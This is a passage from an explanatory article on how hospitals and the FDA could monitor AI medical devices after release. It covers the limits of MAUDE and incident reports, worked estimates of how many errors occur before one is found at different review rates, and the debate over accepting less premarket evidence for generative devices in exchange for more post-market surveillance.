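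The hospital can estimate how much harm goes unreported by checking how many of the late diagnoses found in its review of later scans are also in the incident system. If only 2 of 15 are, staff report roughly 13% of them. The hospital could use that rate to correct the bound, although an estimate from 15 patients is very rough. Incident reports are still useful for discovering new kinds of failure, but they are a poor way to count known ones.

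### What public records can show

Public databases have the same weakness on a larger scale. In the United States, FDA publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in its MAUDE database. FDA warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that they cannot by themselves show how often a device fails or whether it caused the harm. Nobody reports how many patients a device was used on without trouble, so a device with 100 reports may be safer than one with 5. Older counts also miss many adverse events that a separate FDA reporting programme kept from the public until 2019 (Coleman and Pencina, 2025, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*).

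It is harder to determine whether the AI caused harm than to count harms. A report might describe a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed and the device did not flag. An investigator would need the full log entry to know whether the device contributed. Even with that entry, it might be unclear whether the radiologist would have missed the collapsed lung without the device.

The example device shows how misleading the reports could be. Suppose that without it, the radiologists would have overlooked 16 of the 104 collapsed lungs that it misses and 36 of the 936 that it flags, for the original total of 52. With it, they overlook 21 of the first group and 9 of the second. Each year, about 5 patients therefore miss a timely diagnosis because of the blank results, while about 27 get one because of the flags. At best, the database would contain reports on the 21 patients, with no way to tell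 which 5 the device had affected. It would contain no reports on the 27, because their collapsed lungs were diagnosed in time.

Recalls are better evidence of a fault in the device, since the manufacturer has usually investigated the fault before it acts. But a recall may concern a cable, a label or a display rather than the model, and it does not necessarily mean that anyone was harmed. A company that tests its products carefully will find more faults than one that does not, so a lack of recalls can be due to either a good device or poor monitoring.

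### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards?

These limits matter for a proposal in FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices. FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after release. Crowell & Moring say this monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks against preset thresholds, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift.

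The case for accepting monitoring in exchange for less testing before release rests partly on FDA's concern, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing to be practical. Innolitics argues that a study before release covers only one version in one population, and that manufacturers must pay for it before they earn anything, which can bankrupt them. It also argues that monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This last point is sound, although the firm helps companies get such devices to market and so has an interest in lighter requirements.

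The argument for relying on monitoring is stronger when failures are rarer. If one in 1,000 messages from the invented add-on, which writes a message about each of the example device's flags, contains a serious error, the rule of three gives a test of 3,000 messages a 95% chance of including at least one such error. Reading those messages at a minute each would take 50 hours, so there is no good reason to wait for the error to appear in patient care. For the same chance of finding an error that occurs once in 100,000 messages, reviewers would need to read 300,000 messages, which would take 5,000 hours. Monitoring is much more realistic for errors that rare.

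After release, the number of serious errors that occur by the time people find one depends mainly on how much of the output they review. Suppose 100 hospitals use the add-on, which writes 6,700 messages a week in total. If clinicians review a random 1% of messages and recognise every serious error they see, an average of about 100 serious errors will occur by the time they find the first. This takes about 15 weeks if one message in 1,000 contains a serious error. If errors are rarer, it takes longer, but the average is still 100. The average falls to 10 if clinicians review 10% of messages and to 1 if they review all of them.

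Some of this evidence can come from silent trials instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks FDA for examples of when a silent trial would be reliable enough to support FDA's review of a device. Silent trials don't show how clinicians respond to the messages or what changes over the next two years, so monitoring after release is hardest to replace for those two questions.

### The objections

Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps in the evidence on effectiveness, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks the ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers. FDA says the discussion paper is not intended to address that question.

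Under section 522 of the federal device law, FDA can already order some manufacturers to collect data on a marketed device. But according to Coleman and Pencina, the agency has described this authority as limited and acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that FDA may end up relying heavily on companies to provide updates. Those companies would then have a conflict of interest, because they have the most to lose from reporting problems with their devices.

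There is also very little experience with generative devices to base the exchange on. The Congressional Research Service writes that FDA does not appear to have authorised any. Innolitics counts one borderline case from December 2025, UpDoc, which converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol.

The more than 500 comments on the discussion paper offer FDA competing advice, RAPS reports. The Coalition for Health AI wants the agency to keep rigorous review before release and strengthen surveillance afterwards, according to a Targeted News Service headline. Under that approach, monitoring would add to the earlier evidence, not replace it. FDA's advisory committee took a compatible position. According to FDA's meeting summary, members agreed that the evaluation before release should include a monitoring plan, which could be particularly important when little is known about the underlying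 foundation model.

The comments also reopen the question of who would do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter note that FDA asks how to divide it among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. Even if developers took responsibility, as the provider groups in Vaidya's report want, they would need hospitals' logs to measure how often clinicians catch errors, and hospitals may not want to pay to collect those logs. The American Hospital Association represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, according to its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In an earlier consultation, it asked that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", as 24x7 reports.

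That earlier consultation, on all AI devices, drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive found that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted FDA to use its existing rules rather than add requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* also describes the companies' position. Under those rules, as Lenz explains, new verification after release is triggered by a design change, but a generative device can get worse without one. If FDA asked for less evidence before release and left its monitoring rules unchanged, manufacturers would have less to prove, but patients would not get stronger reporting in return.

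### When the exchange would be sound

Coleman and Pencina consider review before release necessary but insufficient, and would reserve extra surveillance for devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. Some of these devices would undergo their original tests again at lengthening intervals, while others would send data on errors and safety events to a registry that hospitals share. The registry could supply the denominators that MAUDE lacks. Its main weakness is that joining would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect fear of liability to persuade manufacturers to join, but a company with poor results has the most reason to stay out. Lengthening the intervals between tests is also risky. If tests take place after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 months, a fault that begins in the ninth month can last for seven months before the next test.

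For the add-on, monitoring could reasonably replace some earlier evidence if the manufacturer had already ruled out the errors that a few thousand test messages can reveal. The manufacturer should then start in a few hospitals where clinicians review every message, and reduce the share they review only after the results meet limits set in advance. Reviewers also have to be able to recognise errors quickly. For example, if a message names the wrong side for a collapsed lung, they can see the error on the X-ray the same day. Monitoring is a poor replacement for earlier evidence in cancer screening, where many more women could receive a wrong all-clear before the first missed cancers appear.

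The patients who face the extra uncertainty should be the ones who stand to benefit, such as those who would otherwise see no specialist. Finally, permission to sell the device should lapse if the manufacturer does not supply the promised data. Otherwise, a manufacturer that stopped looking for errors would report none, and the lack of reports would count as evidence that the device is safe.
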